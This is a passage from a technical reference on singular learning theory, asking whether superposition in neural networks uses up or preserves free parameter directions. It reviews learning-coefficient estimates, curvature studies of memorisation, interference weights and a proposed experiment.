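The last column gives the discount formula's value for a connection of strength √p. So for a connection of fixed strength, the formula measures volume, not slope (this reference's own derivation). Bushnaq and colleagues write the strength as ε^k. If k stays constant while ε shrinks, the connection weakens along with the tolerance, and the slope is reduced by the factor 1 − 2k. But the connections in a trained network don't weaken when we choose a stricter tolerance, so k falls. For p = 10⁻⁶, k is 1/4 at ε = 10⁻¹² and 1/8 at ε = 10⁻²⁴, while the slope is 1/2 at both. The discount therefore does not give the effective parameter count of a fixed network.

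The two measures are still related, because the log volume lost is the slope added up over every tolerance from 1 down to ε. At ε = 10⁻¹², the slope is zero over the first six powers of ten and ½ over the next six, so its average is half the average for an always-active feature.

A Bayesian learner's preference between solutions depends on volume. At ε = 10⁻¹², pinning a weight lowers a solution's odds by a factor of about a thousand if the weight is for the rare feature, and a million if it is for the common one. The approximation λ·log n gives a factor of a million for both because it leaves out a constant that depends on p. That constant becomes negligible as n grows if the number of features stays fixed, but with many thousands of rare features the constants add up.

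The slope instead determines the expected excess loss on new data. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, uses the fact that this excess equals the growth in free energy from one more sample, minus the unavoidable loss. For large n, it is λ/n, where λ is the slope. A weight with slope ½ therefore adds 1/(2n), whether its feature is rare or common. Errors on a rare feature matter less often, but the learner has also had fewer examples from which to set the weight, and the two effects cancel.

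So the argument that features use up free directions is right about the slope, and the argument from sparsity is partly right about the volume. But the volume depends on the range we allow for w. If w could lie between −10 and 10, the rare feature would remove 4/7 as much log volume as the common one at ε = 10⁻¹², instead of half.

### What a training set can resolve

For a Bayesian learner with n samples, the tolerance is about 1/n, so the condition ε < p means that the feature is expected to fire more than once in the training data (np > 1). Lau and colleagues' estimator of λ gives a smooth version of this threshold. In its simplest form, it samples parameter settings with weight exp(−n × loss) and multiplies the average rise in loss by n. For the weight above, doubling the estimate gives an effective parameter count of 0.06 if the feature fires 0.1 times on average, 0.51 if it fires once,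 0.90 if it fires three times and 1.00 if it fires ten times.

Vaintrob notes in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that work on singular learning theory often includes an extra factor of log n in the tolerance. With a trillion samples, that factor would raise the threshold from one firing to about 28.

A trillion is a reasonable round number for a large language model if we count each token of training text as a sample. It gives these values:

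| What the weight affects | Share of inputs | Expected occurrences | Effective count from slope | Share of constraint by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature active on 1% of inputs | 10⁻² | 10 billion | 1 | 5/6 |
| A feature active on one input in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two independent features together, each active on one input in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two independent features together, each active on one input in a million | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
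| Two independent features together, each active on one input in 10 million | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Measured by the slope, the weights that compute a feature are free only if the feature hardly ever occurs in the training data, in which case the network couldn't have learned it. Suppose that storing a feature pins 100 weights that would otherwise be free, and that ignoring it adds an error of 1 each time it fires. A Bayesian learner benefits from storing the feature after about 300 firings, and measured by the slope, all 100 weights are pinned by then. Measured by volume, each weight counts as only about a fifth of a full constraint if n is a trillion.

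Another reason not to call a feature's own weights free is that, at a tolerance above p, each weight can move through its whole range, which may include a value at which the network no longer computes the feature. If it does, superposition preserves the freedom only because we count a network without the feature as equivalent to one with it.

This objection doesn't apply to weights that matter only when two features fire together. The network can compute both features correctly on nearly every input and still leave such a weight free, as in the last two rows. With a trillion samples, the argument from sparsity therefore works best for interactions between independent features that each fire on fewer than about one input in a million. It is weaker if many such pairs depend on the same weight, because their constraints add up.

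These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples, and gradient descent may not behave like a Bayesian learner. If training noise is larger than 1/n, more directions will behave as free than the table suggests.

### Vaintrob's objection to exact singularities

A singularity here is a point where the set of best parameters has a degenerate shape, like the crossing point in L = w₁²w₂². Vaintrob accepts that the volume of low-loss parameter space controls how well a Bayesian learner generalises, but denies that exact singularities explain this volume at realistic amounts of data.

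The main example is a network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x) = a₁tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The network should output zero for every input. It does so if either all the a's or all the b's are zero, whatever values the others take, so the best solutions form two sets that cross at a singularity. Inputs come from a normal distribution, and Vaintrob rewrites the average squared output as a sum of squared coefficients, one for each Hermite polynomial (a standard series of polynomials suited to that distribution). Each polynomial is a mode of the function the network could wrongly produce.

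The coefficients shrink rapidly with polynomial order. If a mode adds much less than 1/n to the loss, it can't be detected from n samples, and the parameters can change its coefficient freely. A high-order mode therefore behaves like a very rare feature, constraining the parameters only at tolerances smaller than the one available. The λ measured at n samples can be at most about half the number of visible modes. Vaintrob predicts that this λ grows as (log n)², so the free energy grows as (log n)³ instead of the usual log n. A sampling experiment agreed with the prediction, though Vaintrob warns that such measurements are delicate at small tolerances.

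The post gave the limiting value of λ as 64 and concluded that reaching it would take an astronomical amount of data. Gerraty, a doctoral candidate working on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, objected that the true limit is much lower. Vaintrob agreed in the comments and said that Sumio Watanabe had pointed out the same error by email. Watanabe's formula in the 2026 paper gives λ = 5.65 for a width of 128, so in the limit the network has only about 11 effective parameters out of 256.

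This correction changes the estimate for the example considerably, because a limit of 64 requires at least 128 visible modes and a limit of 5.65 requires only 12. The squared coefficient of the mode of order k falls roughly like exp(−π√k), and only odd orders occur. By that rule, the 128th mode becomes visible at around 10²² samples and the 12th at a few million. For a width of 10,000, Watanabe's formula gives a limit of 50, which requires 100 modes and around 10¹⁹ samples. On these rough figures, a realistic dataset could bring the small network close to its limit, but not the wide one.

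Vaintrob replied that the correction leaves the main issue intact, and Gerraty was inclined to accept this for the tanh network. But Gerraty disputed that the conclusion carries over to other activation functions, because some networks have a λ that does not depend on width. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for linear networks. With one input, one output and no biases, the formula gives λ = ½ for any hidden width of two or more, so widening the network doesn't delay the limit. Gerraty added that under some conditions λ is also independent of width in ReLU networks. Vaintrob conceded the point for linear networks and for activation functions whose power series have few terms.

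Watanabe, who does not discuss Vaintrob's post, argues that singularities remain important in wide networks. His example is a tanh network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, again learning to output zero. If only the output weights are trained, the expected excess loss on new data is about 500,000/n. If both layers are trained, it is at most about 13,737/n, even though that doubles the number of trained parameters. Degeneracy has a large effect here, but the result assumes that n is much larger than the width, so it doesn't show how large n must be before the limit applies.

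Vaintrob argues more generally in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that exact singularities are fragile. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If some are exactly zero, singular learning theory makes a special prediction about factoring the matrix into two smaller ones. In trained networks, most singular values instead follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to about i^−0.3 to i^−0.5. Many are small, but no gap separates them from the large ones, so no sample size would let us treat the small ones as zero and the large ones as fully resolved.

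The same difficulty would arise if there were no gap in frequency between common and rare features. Suppose the i-th most common feature is active on 1/i² of inputs and fixes one weight. At a million samples, about 1,000 features have an expected count above one, and at a trillion samples, about a million do. The measured λ keeps rising with more data as long as there are rarer features to resolve, so the number of free directions that superposition leaves is defined only for a given amount of data.

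This objection applies less to the exact counts for polygons. Vaintrob makes an exception for models with around 20 parameters, and the main polygon model has 18. Its features are also all equally common, so they all become visible at about the same tolerance. In a language model, we can still measure λ at a finite tolerance, and Vaintrob regards such measurements as well grounded, but we shouldn't read the result as a count of exactly free directions.

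### Directions that matter on only a few inputs

The average loss doesn't show which inputs a weight affects. In the example pw², the loss rises by w² on inputs where the feature is active and doesn't change on the others. If we averaged over only the inputs where the feature is active, p would be 1, and sparsity would no longer reduce the weight's effect on the average loss.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) make the choice of inputs explicit in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their data-refined coefficient is λ calculated with the loss on a chosen data distribution instead of the training distribution. They can also vary the weights in only one part of the network and hold the rest fixed.

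They applied it to a small language model with two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Two of the heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Their estimated coefficients were nearly identical on the full training distribution, but one was clearly higher than the other on computer code, which suggested that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Consistent with this, removing that head did the most damage on examples with more punctuation and special characters. Other heads, which had memorised common sequences of tokens, had lower coefficients on code than on the full distribution.

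Among the second-layer heads that memorised sequences, those that memorised more tended to have higher coefficients on the full distribution. This fits the view that storing more uses up free directions, but Wang and colleagues did not add sequences to a head and measure the change. They caution that the trained model may not be at a minimum of the loss and that the coefficient estimates may be inaccurate, though they expect the ordering of the heads to be right.

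The exact data-refined coefficient λ is less sensitive to how often inputs occur than these estimates are. Making some inputs more common and others rarer, without removing any, multiplies the average behavioural loss by at most a constant factor, which changes the volume but not λ. Removing inputs can only lower λ or leave it the same. So if the training data included code, an exact coefficient for the behavioural loss could not be higher on code than on the full distribution, but the estimates for the induction heads were. The estimates use the training loss, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them, but a finite tolerance would explain the rise. The inputs that constrain these heads are more common in code, so more of the heads' directions change the average loss by more than the tolerance.

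Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, go further and try to find which parameter directions matter on each input. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single direction in parameter space implements this fact, even if it involves weights in several layers. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the parameters along that direction changes the output. On all other inputs, removing the direction completely should have no effect.

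Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's parameters as a sum of components, each with as many entries as the network has parameters. It trains the components to meet three conditions:

- Together they add up to the original parameters.
- Only a few of them are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which means that its weight matrices have low rank and that it involves few layers.

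For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. In the toy model of superposition, this recovered one component for each feature, up to a small error. The method also separated the functions in a model that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and in a version where a single function spans several layers. Braun and colleagues say challenges remain before it can be applied to larger models.

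The toy model also shows why a component may be only approximately free when its feature is inactive. In the pentagon with graded features, an active neighbour causes a false reading of the inactive feature. Deleting the inactive feature's component removes that reading, so the output changes.

Leaving such interference aside, suppose a network has 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs and each with its own component. A typical input uses about ten components, and the other 990 could be removed without affecting the output on that input. But every component is needed for some inputs in the dataset. Superposition therefore leaves most parameter directions free on any one input, but the network uses the same parameters on every input. A parameter change keeps the average rise in loss below the tolerance ε only if the inputs that need the changed components are rare enough or the change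 is small enough.

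## Curvature and interactions in trained language and vision models

Researchers can use text that a language model has memorised word for word to study parameter directions that matter on only a few inputs, since most memorised passages come up very rarely. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the weights a model uses to recite such passages lie mostly in directions along which the average loss is nearly flat.

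### Approximating curvature in a large model

A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries, which is too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues approximate the Hessian with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices. The first, A, holds the average product of each pair of activations entering the weight matrix. The second, G, holds the same averages for the gradients of the loss at the matrix's outputs. For the language model, they averaged over about 20 million tokens.

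Each eigenvector of A is a direction in the incoming activations, and each eigenvector of G is a direction in the outputs. One eigenvector from each defines a component of the weight matrix, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along that component as the product of their eigenvalues. A component therefore has zero curvature if the activations are always zero along its input direction or if its output direction never affects the loss. These are the first two of the three sources of freedom in a layer.

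### Sharp on one input, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues used OLMo-2 7B, whose pretraining data are public, as their main language model. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens from that data, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also trained vision transformers with 86 million parameters to classify images, after giving random labels to 10% of the training images. A classifier can get those labels right only by memorising them.

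At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of OLMo-2, activations along the flattest half of the directions were on average 23.1% stronger for memorised text than for other text. Along the steepest 10%, they were 26% stronger for other text. In the last layer of the vision transformer, the steepest 10% responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorised ones.

This is compatible with earlier studies that found the loss is unusually sharp around memorised examples, because those studies measured curvature on one example at a time. Suppose a direction matters only for one memorised passage, which makes up a millionth of the data, and has a curvature of 100 on that passage. Its average curvature over all the data is 0.0001. A direction that matters on a tenth of the data and has a curvature of 1 there has an average curvature of 0.1, a thousand times higher.

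Merullo and colleagues explain that the sharp directions of different examples point different ways, so averaging over examples dilutes them. They describe this as the directions largely cancelling, but the curvature K-FAC estimates is never negative and so can't cancel.

### Deleting the flat directions

To test whether the model depends on these directions, they edited two of the MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. In each matrix they kept the components with the highest curvature, which together accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The share of memorised passages that the model could recite fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share for a separate set of famous quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

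Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78% on which person runs a company but hardly changed on the largest city in a country. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern fits the idea that features that fire less often have lower average curvature.

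Arithmetic errors are harder to explain by rarity. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorised arithmetic problems or uses narrow, specialised directions for exact calculation, but don't claim to know which.

After a similar edit, the vision transformer reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the images that had random labels, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Some of the directions that memorisation had used up were therefore making the model worse at classifying new images.

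Deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no data, suppressed recitation in the language model about as well as the curvature edit did, so the edit's success isn't strong evidence for curvature in particular. However, the curvature edit did better in the vision transformer, and only the curvature ordering separated memorised from ordinary text consistently across bands of directions.

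### Why both accounts can cite this result

The finding that rarely used content adds little curvature supports the view that superposition preserves free directions. At a loose enough tolerance, the weights that store a memorised passage can move a long way. But deleting these directions destroys what they store, which supports the opposing view that they are in use. Each view is right about a different quantity, as with volume and slope in the previous section.

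The edit also shows that small constraints add up. Each deleted component was nearly flat, but together they could account for up to 40% of the curvature in the edited matrices. Removing them raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84. The loss therefore rose by 0.18 nats, so the deleted directions together don't count as free at any tolerance below 0.18 nats.

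However, the experiment doesn't directly support either account, because it didn't vary superposition or count features. Low average curvature along the weights of a rare feature follows from rarity alone, so it would also appear in a network wide enough to give each feature its own dimension.

K-FAC also discards the information needed to measure interactions between features, because it averages activations and gradients separately. In the earlier example of two layers of width 2, features A and B never fire together. Suppose each fires on 1% of inputs. The weights W₁₁ and W₂₂ each affect the output on 1% of inputs, so their curvatures are proportional to 0.01, while W₁₂ and W₂₁ never affect it, so their curvatures are zero. But each activation is on for 1% of inputs and each neuron affects the output on 1%, so K-FAC gives all four weights a curvature proportional to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

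The approximation therefore treats A and B as independent. It underestimates the curvature of the weights that compute the features and assigns some curvature to free weights. A K-FAC spectrum can separate common content from rare content, but it can't test the argument from sparsity, because that argument depends on how often features fire together.

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding structure in activations that came out of Apollo Research's work on modularity. The method first finds the principal components of each layer's activations and drops those with almost no variance. It then computes how each remaining direction affects the next layer, drops those with no effect, and rotates the rest so that each should affect as few directions in the next layer as possible.

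To test whether interactions had become sparser, they built a graph in which each edge connects a direction in one layer to a direction in the next. They then deleted edges, weakest first, until performance fell below a set level. As a baseline, they ran the same test on ordinary principal components.

On small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, the new basis needed fewer edges for every layer and random seed. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The method also isolated a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did. Setting that direction to its correct value for each image raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

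In transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the attention layer always needed fewer edges in the new basis, but the MLP layer needed fewer in only three of five models.

The gains were small on language models. In GPT2-small, the researchers could delete between 80% and 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis did slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy and the directions were no easier to interpret. It was consistently sparser in Tinystories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories. The researchers wrote that even a similar improvement in GPT2-small, such as deleting 90% of edges instead of 80%, would not have been enough for their purposes.

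After the tests, Lucius Bushnaq's best guess was that the method wrongly assumes language models have no superposition, and that no set of perpendicular directions can separate their features. That would explain the failure whether superposition uses up free directions or preserves them. If 1,000 features share 100 dimensions, a basis with 100 directions has to mix them.

The result fits the earlier finding that features in superposition can use up the freedom that comes from unused dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B had few unused directions, so dropping them could do little to simplify the network. But the test didn't measure freedom in individual weights, which is where the argument from sparsity applies. GPT2-small might also have needed more data, since the Tinystories basis came from a larger dataset.

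Bushnaq's later work looks for structure in parameters instead of activations. It includes the attribution-based parameter decomposition described in the previous section, which allows more components than a layer has dimensions, and the curvature study, which Bushnaq co-authored. K-FAC still uses one set of perpendicular directions for the activations and another for the gradients, so it can separate broad bands of common and rare content but can't give each superposed feature its own component.

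### Interference weights

Many of the virtual weights between superposed features are nonzero only because the feature directions overlap. In the Anthropic note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and distinguish them from real weights, which do useful work. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

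The toy model of superposition had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and each feature was active on 2% of inputs. Its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. For this task, the real weights are the 100 entries that connect each feature to itself, and the rest are interference weights. A second model, trained from a different random start, also had real weights that were all clearly positive, but its interference weights were unrelated to the first model's, so the task evidently left many of them undetermined.

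Olah and colleagues don't count free directions, but the number must lie between 190 and 1,900. W has 2,000 entries. If only the 100 real weights had to stay fixed, 1,900 directions would be free, including the 190 ways to rotate a 20-dimensional space. If all 4,950 distinct interference weights also had to stay fixed, only the 190 rotations would be free. The actual number depends on how much each interference weight affects the loss and on the tolerance. In one of their tests, a weight counted as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

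Comparing networks trained from different random starts can't determine the number of degenerate directions either. Two solutions may have different interference weights and still be separate minima, with no low-loss path between them and no way to change the parameters around either one without raising the loss.

In a variant of the toy model, there were two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two features from only one set. The virtual weights between the sets varied more widely than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This favours preservation of degenerate directions, because a large negative weight can change considerably while the inactive feature's readout stays below the ReLU's threshold. But all these weights come from the same matrix W, so they can't all vary independently.

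The note also describes how superposition can reduce the number of constraints on a network's weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one dimension as an opposite pair. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so the second feature adds no constraint beyond the first. Features with separate dimensions would need two weights. Features at other angles share weights only partly, and Olah and colleagues expect that case to be harder to describe.

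Real and interference weights don't always differ in size. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and random connections between features, the sizes of the two kinds overlapped. The same overlap has been reported in a one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64-encoded text. We therefore can't find the free directions of a network just by looking for its small weights.

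Interference can also reduce the loss. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that active features reinforce one another's readouts. This happened with both synthetic data and internet text, especially when the hidden layer was narrow or training used weight decay. These overlaps reduce the loss when the features fire together, which correlated features often do, so changing the overlaps raises the loss.

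### Learning coefficients during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that estimates of λ can fall as well as rise while a transformer learns. If every new ability used up free directions, the estimates should only rise. The study tracked the estimate through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, and divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off.

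The model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then common sequences of three or four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, it began to form heads that attend to the previous token, which the later induction heads depend on. The estimated λ fell during this stage, so the model became more degenerate while it gained a new mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that interactions between heads are involved but do not establish the cause.

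The researchers have a better explanation for a second model, a small transformer trained to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Its estimated λ fell for most of training, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so its output depended on only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Changes to the weights that served the other dimensions then had little effect on the output, which the researchers conjecture accounts for part of the fall in λ.

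This is the freedom that comes from unused dimensions, and here training increased it. We can't tell whether superposition was responsible, because Hoogland and colleagues didn't measure how many features the model represented. The model might have packed the same features into fewer dimensions or dropped some of them. Its predictions for unusually large inputs got worse in these stages, which suggests it stopped computing some of what it had computed before.

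Hoogland and colleagues present the two models as case studies and don't claim that other transformers develop the same way. According to Levine, it is still a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

### Compressibility and the size of the estimates

Free directions should make a network easier to compress, because a parameter that can vary without changing the loss can be stored with less precision. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using language models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5.

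Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more possible values. The relationship was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98), but the fits exclude checkpoints outside that range. Estimated λ also rose steadily during training in all but the three smallest models.

The correlation supports the idea that the estimates measure something about how precisely the weights are set. But the required precision also rose with training time, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with it. The tolerance of 0.5 is also large. It allows the model's perplexity to rise by about 65%, so many rare features could disappear without exceeding it.

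The estimates themselves are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list this among the serious problems with current methods. Their settings suggest one reason. The sampler weighs a loss term with strength 30 against a term with strength 300 that pulls the parameters back to their trained values. If the loss is quadratic and the sampler has run for long enough, a direction of curvature h contributes

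½ × 30h / (30h + 300).

A fully constrained direction contributes ½ to the estimate. At these settings, a direction contributes more than ¼ only if its curvature is above 10. A weight that matters on one token in 10,000 would need a curvature of 100,000 on those tokens to reach that threshold. The weights of rare features therefore barely affect the estimates, which provide little evidence about whether such features use up free directions. A rise in the estimate during training shows that directions affecting common text became more constrained.

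Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, also found that under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. The estimate therefore partly describes networks that behave differently from the trained one.

### A count that keeps growing

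To avoid this, Ji and colleagues kept the weights within a region where the model's predictions hardly changed. They measured the curvature of each of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs at 154 checkpoints, using a task in which the model has to close nested brackets. From these curvatures, they could calculate the estimate of λ at any resolution without sampling.

The number of constrained directions never levelled off. Over a hundredfold increase in resolution, it grew as the 0.6 power of the resolution, becoming about 16 times larger. Vaintrob's argument about power laws would lead us to expect this, since the curvatures had no gap between large and small values.

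A growth rate of 0.6 means that the i-th steepest direction has a curvature proportional to about i^−1.7. The previous section's example, in which the i-th most common feature is active on 1/i² of inputs, would give a growth rate of 0.5. The similarity suggests that rare features may produce this spectrum, but other causes are possible, and all the inputs here were strings of brackets.

Ji and colleagues also intervened on the network's activations to identify 26 components that carry out the bracket task. As these components became more important to the model's predictions, the number of constrained directions in them changed little. The increase in importance came mostly from steeper curvature in directions that were already constrained. A component can therefore take on a larger role without using up many more free directions, at least at the resolution they used. In the other components,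 the number of constrained directions followed changes in importance more closely.

They then looked at whether components constrain one another. For the eight heads in the first layer, the joint estimate of λ was 5.8% lower than the sum of the individual estimates. The heads partly duplicate one another, so a change in one can offset a change in another. The same happens with the loss L = (w₁ + w₂)². If we hold one parameter fixed, only one value of the other minimizes the loss. But raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so there is one free direction.

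The arguments about superposition concern the opposite case, the cross-shaped landscape L = w₁²w₂². A quadratic approximation can't detect that kind of interaction, because all second derivatives are zero at the origin. Ji and colleagues estimated the next, fourth-order term for single components and found that it changed the count by only about 0.03% at a moderate resolution. So interactions of this kind inside a head or MLP had almost no effect on the count close to the trained weights.

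For pairs of components, they measured how much changing one altered the network's response to the other, beyond what the curvature predicted. They compared this with the effect of removing both components minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Over training, the two quantities correlated at about 0.15 for 43 pairs in the bracket circuit and 0.05 for 43 control pairs.

That association is weak and comes from one model and one artificial task. On natural text containing brackets, the agreement between a component's estimated λ and its importance fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Each head or MLP also carries many features, so measuring pairs of components can't show whether features that rarely fire together constrain each other less.

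## An experiment that would separate the two accounts

No published experiment seems to have changed how often features fire together, kept everything else fixed, and counted the free directions. In the toy models of Guo and colleagues, the features fire independently, so the co-activation probability q falls whenever the firing probability p does. Neubauer and Assis varied co-activation, but the features also became more common as co-activation increased.

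The two accounts disagree about how much q matters. It should have little effect if the constraints on the parameters come from computing each feature, but a large effect if they come from interference between features that fire together. The experiment below is this reference's own proposal, and it could prove either account wrong.

### The network and its inputs

The inputs have up to 96 features. Each is usually zero and takes a value between −1 and 1 when it is active. The network has to output the absolute value of every feature. This is a nonlinear computation, and the correct output for each feature doesn't depend on the others, so the task stays the same when q changes. The AND of two features would be a poor choice, because it would always be zero if the features never fired together.

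In the toy model of superposition, each new feature adds parameters. This experiment keeps the number of trained parameters constant. Each feature enters along a fixed direction in a 32-dimensional space, with the directions spread as evenly as possible, so superposition begins with the 33rd feature. Two trained 32 × 32 matrices, with a ReLU between them, transform the resulting vector. Fixed readout directions and a final ReLU then give one output per feature. With 32 hidden biases and one bias shared by all the outputs, the network has 2,081 trained parameters for any number of features.

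We vary the number of features from 16 to 96, the width from 32 to 128, and p from 0.01 to 0.001, one at a time. In the decisive variation, we fix the number of features at 96, the width at 32 and p at 0.01. Each feature has one partner, whose direction overlaps with its own. Partners fire together with probability q, and no other features fire together.

| Condition | q for partners | Inputs with one active feature | Inputs with two |
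|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 96% | 0 |
| Half the independent rate | 0.00005 | 95.5% | 0.24% |
| Five times the independent rate | 0.0005 | 91.2% | 2.4% |
| Clustered | 0.005 | 48% | 24% |

Every feature fires on 1% of inputs in all four rows. At most 100 such features can be mutually exclusive, so the design uses at most 96. Even in the last row, half of each feature's firings occur without its partner, because two features that always fired together would amount to a single feature.

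We first train one network and measure it on all four sets of inputs. Its behavioural loss is a weighted sum of the losses on empty, one-feature and two-feature inputs, and only the weights in that sum differ between rows. We then train a new network for each row, since training may rearrange the overlaps to suit the data. We measure all the new networks on the same set of inputs so that they are comparable. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise estimates λ under one fixed loss function for models trained with different settings.

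### What each account predicts

Suppose that K directions in parameter space affect the outputs only when partners fire together. The curvature along each is proportional to q, so a tenfold rise in q lowers the log volume by ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 per direction. Dividing the total drop by 1.15 therefore gives K. The middle two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the share of one-feature inputs differs by less than 5% between them, which changes the log volume by only about 0.02 per direction.

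In the predictions below, λ is the slope at a tolerance of p/10, and the log volume is for a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than every nonzero q.

| Change | If features use up free directions | If sparsity preserves them |
|---|---|---|
| From 32 to 96 mutually exclusive features, width 32 | λ rises; log volume falls with each feature | λ and log volume hardly change |
| From width 32 to 128, same 96 features | λ falls from near its maximum, as a share of all parameters; log volume lost per parameter falls | Both are low at either width |
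| p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, with q = p² | λ stays the same; log volume rises by 1.15 per pinned direction | λ stays low; log volume rises by 2.3 per pinned direction |
| q rises from 0 to 0.005, with p fixed | λ and log volume hardly change | λ rises once q passes the tolerance; log volume falls by 1.15K for each tenfold rise in q |

The main result is the log volume lost when the number of features increases from 32 to 96 at width 32. If the loss is nearly as large for mutually exclusive features as for clustered ones, rare co-activation doesn't preserve free directions. If the loss is close to zero for mutually exclusive features and large for clustered ones, adding features doesn't in itself use up free directions. A result in between would show how much of the loss comes from co-activation.

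We should repeat the experiment with features that take only the values −1, 0 and 1, since on-or-off features used up fewer free directions than graded ones in the polygons.

### Estimating λ by sampling

The standard estimator, from *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explores the parameters around a solution w* with many small random steps. Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. If the sampler works properly, it visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

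exp(−t·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where t determines how strongly it avoids high losses and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = t × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

For L = w² and a weak pull, the average of w² is 1/(2t), so λ̂ = ½, which is the correct value, and a free direction adds nothing to λ̂. The tolerance is roughly 1/t. For n training samples, the paper sets t = n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million samples. It calculates each gradient from a small batch of data, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

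The same samples give the log volume. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the fact that the free energy grows with t at a rate equal to the average rise in loss. If we plot λ̂ against ln t, the area under the curve up to a chosen t is the log volume lost at the corresponding tolerance. Running the sampler from very small t up to 10⁸ therefore covers every tolerance in the design.

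The shape of this curve is a further test. If some directions matter only when partners fire together, the curve should rise around t = 1/p = 100 and again, by K/2, around t = 1/q = 20,000 (for q = 0.00005). Both rises will be gradual because some weights affect the outputs more strongly than others. The network is also small enough for us to calculate its whole Hessian and compare the two counts.

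### Faults of the estimator

If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't travel far enough, so the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or cause it to diverge. *The Local Learning Coefficient* recommends calculating what fraction of steps a sampler with an exact correction would accept, and aiming for 90% to 95%. Its advice to increase the step size when acceptance is lower is a mistake, because larger steps make the errors worse. It also recommends discarding samples until the loss levels off, and warns that a strong pull towards w* can hide the shape of the loss.

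Although λ can't be negative, λ̂ is negative if the samples have a lower average loss than w*. Chen and colleagues got negative values at highly singular polygons because the sampler had moved to a polygon with a lower loss. To fix this, they chose step sizes by hand, up to 100 times smaller for the most singular polygons than for the 5-gon and 6-gon. They also discarded any run in which more than 5% of the samples had a loss below the starting value.

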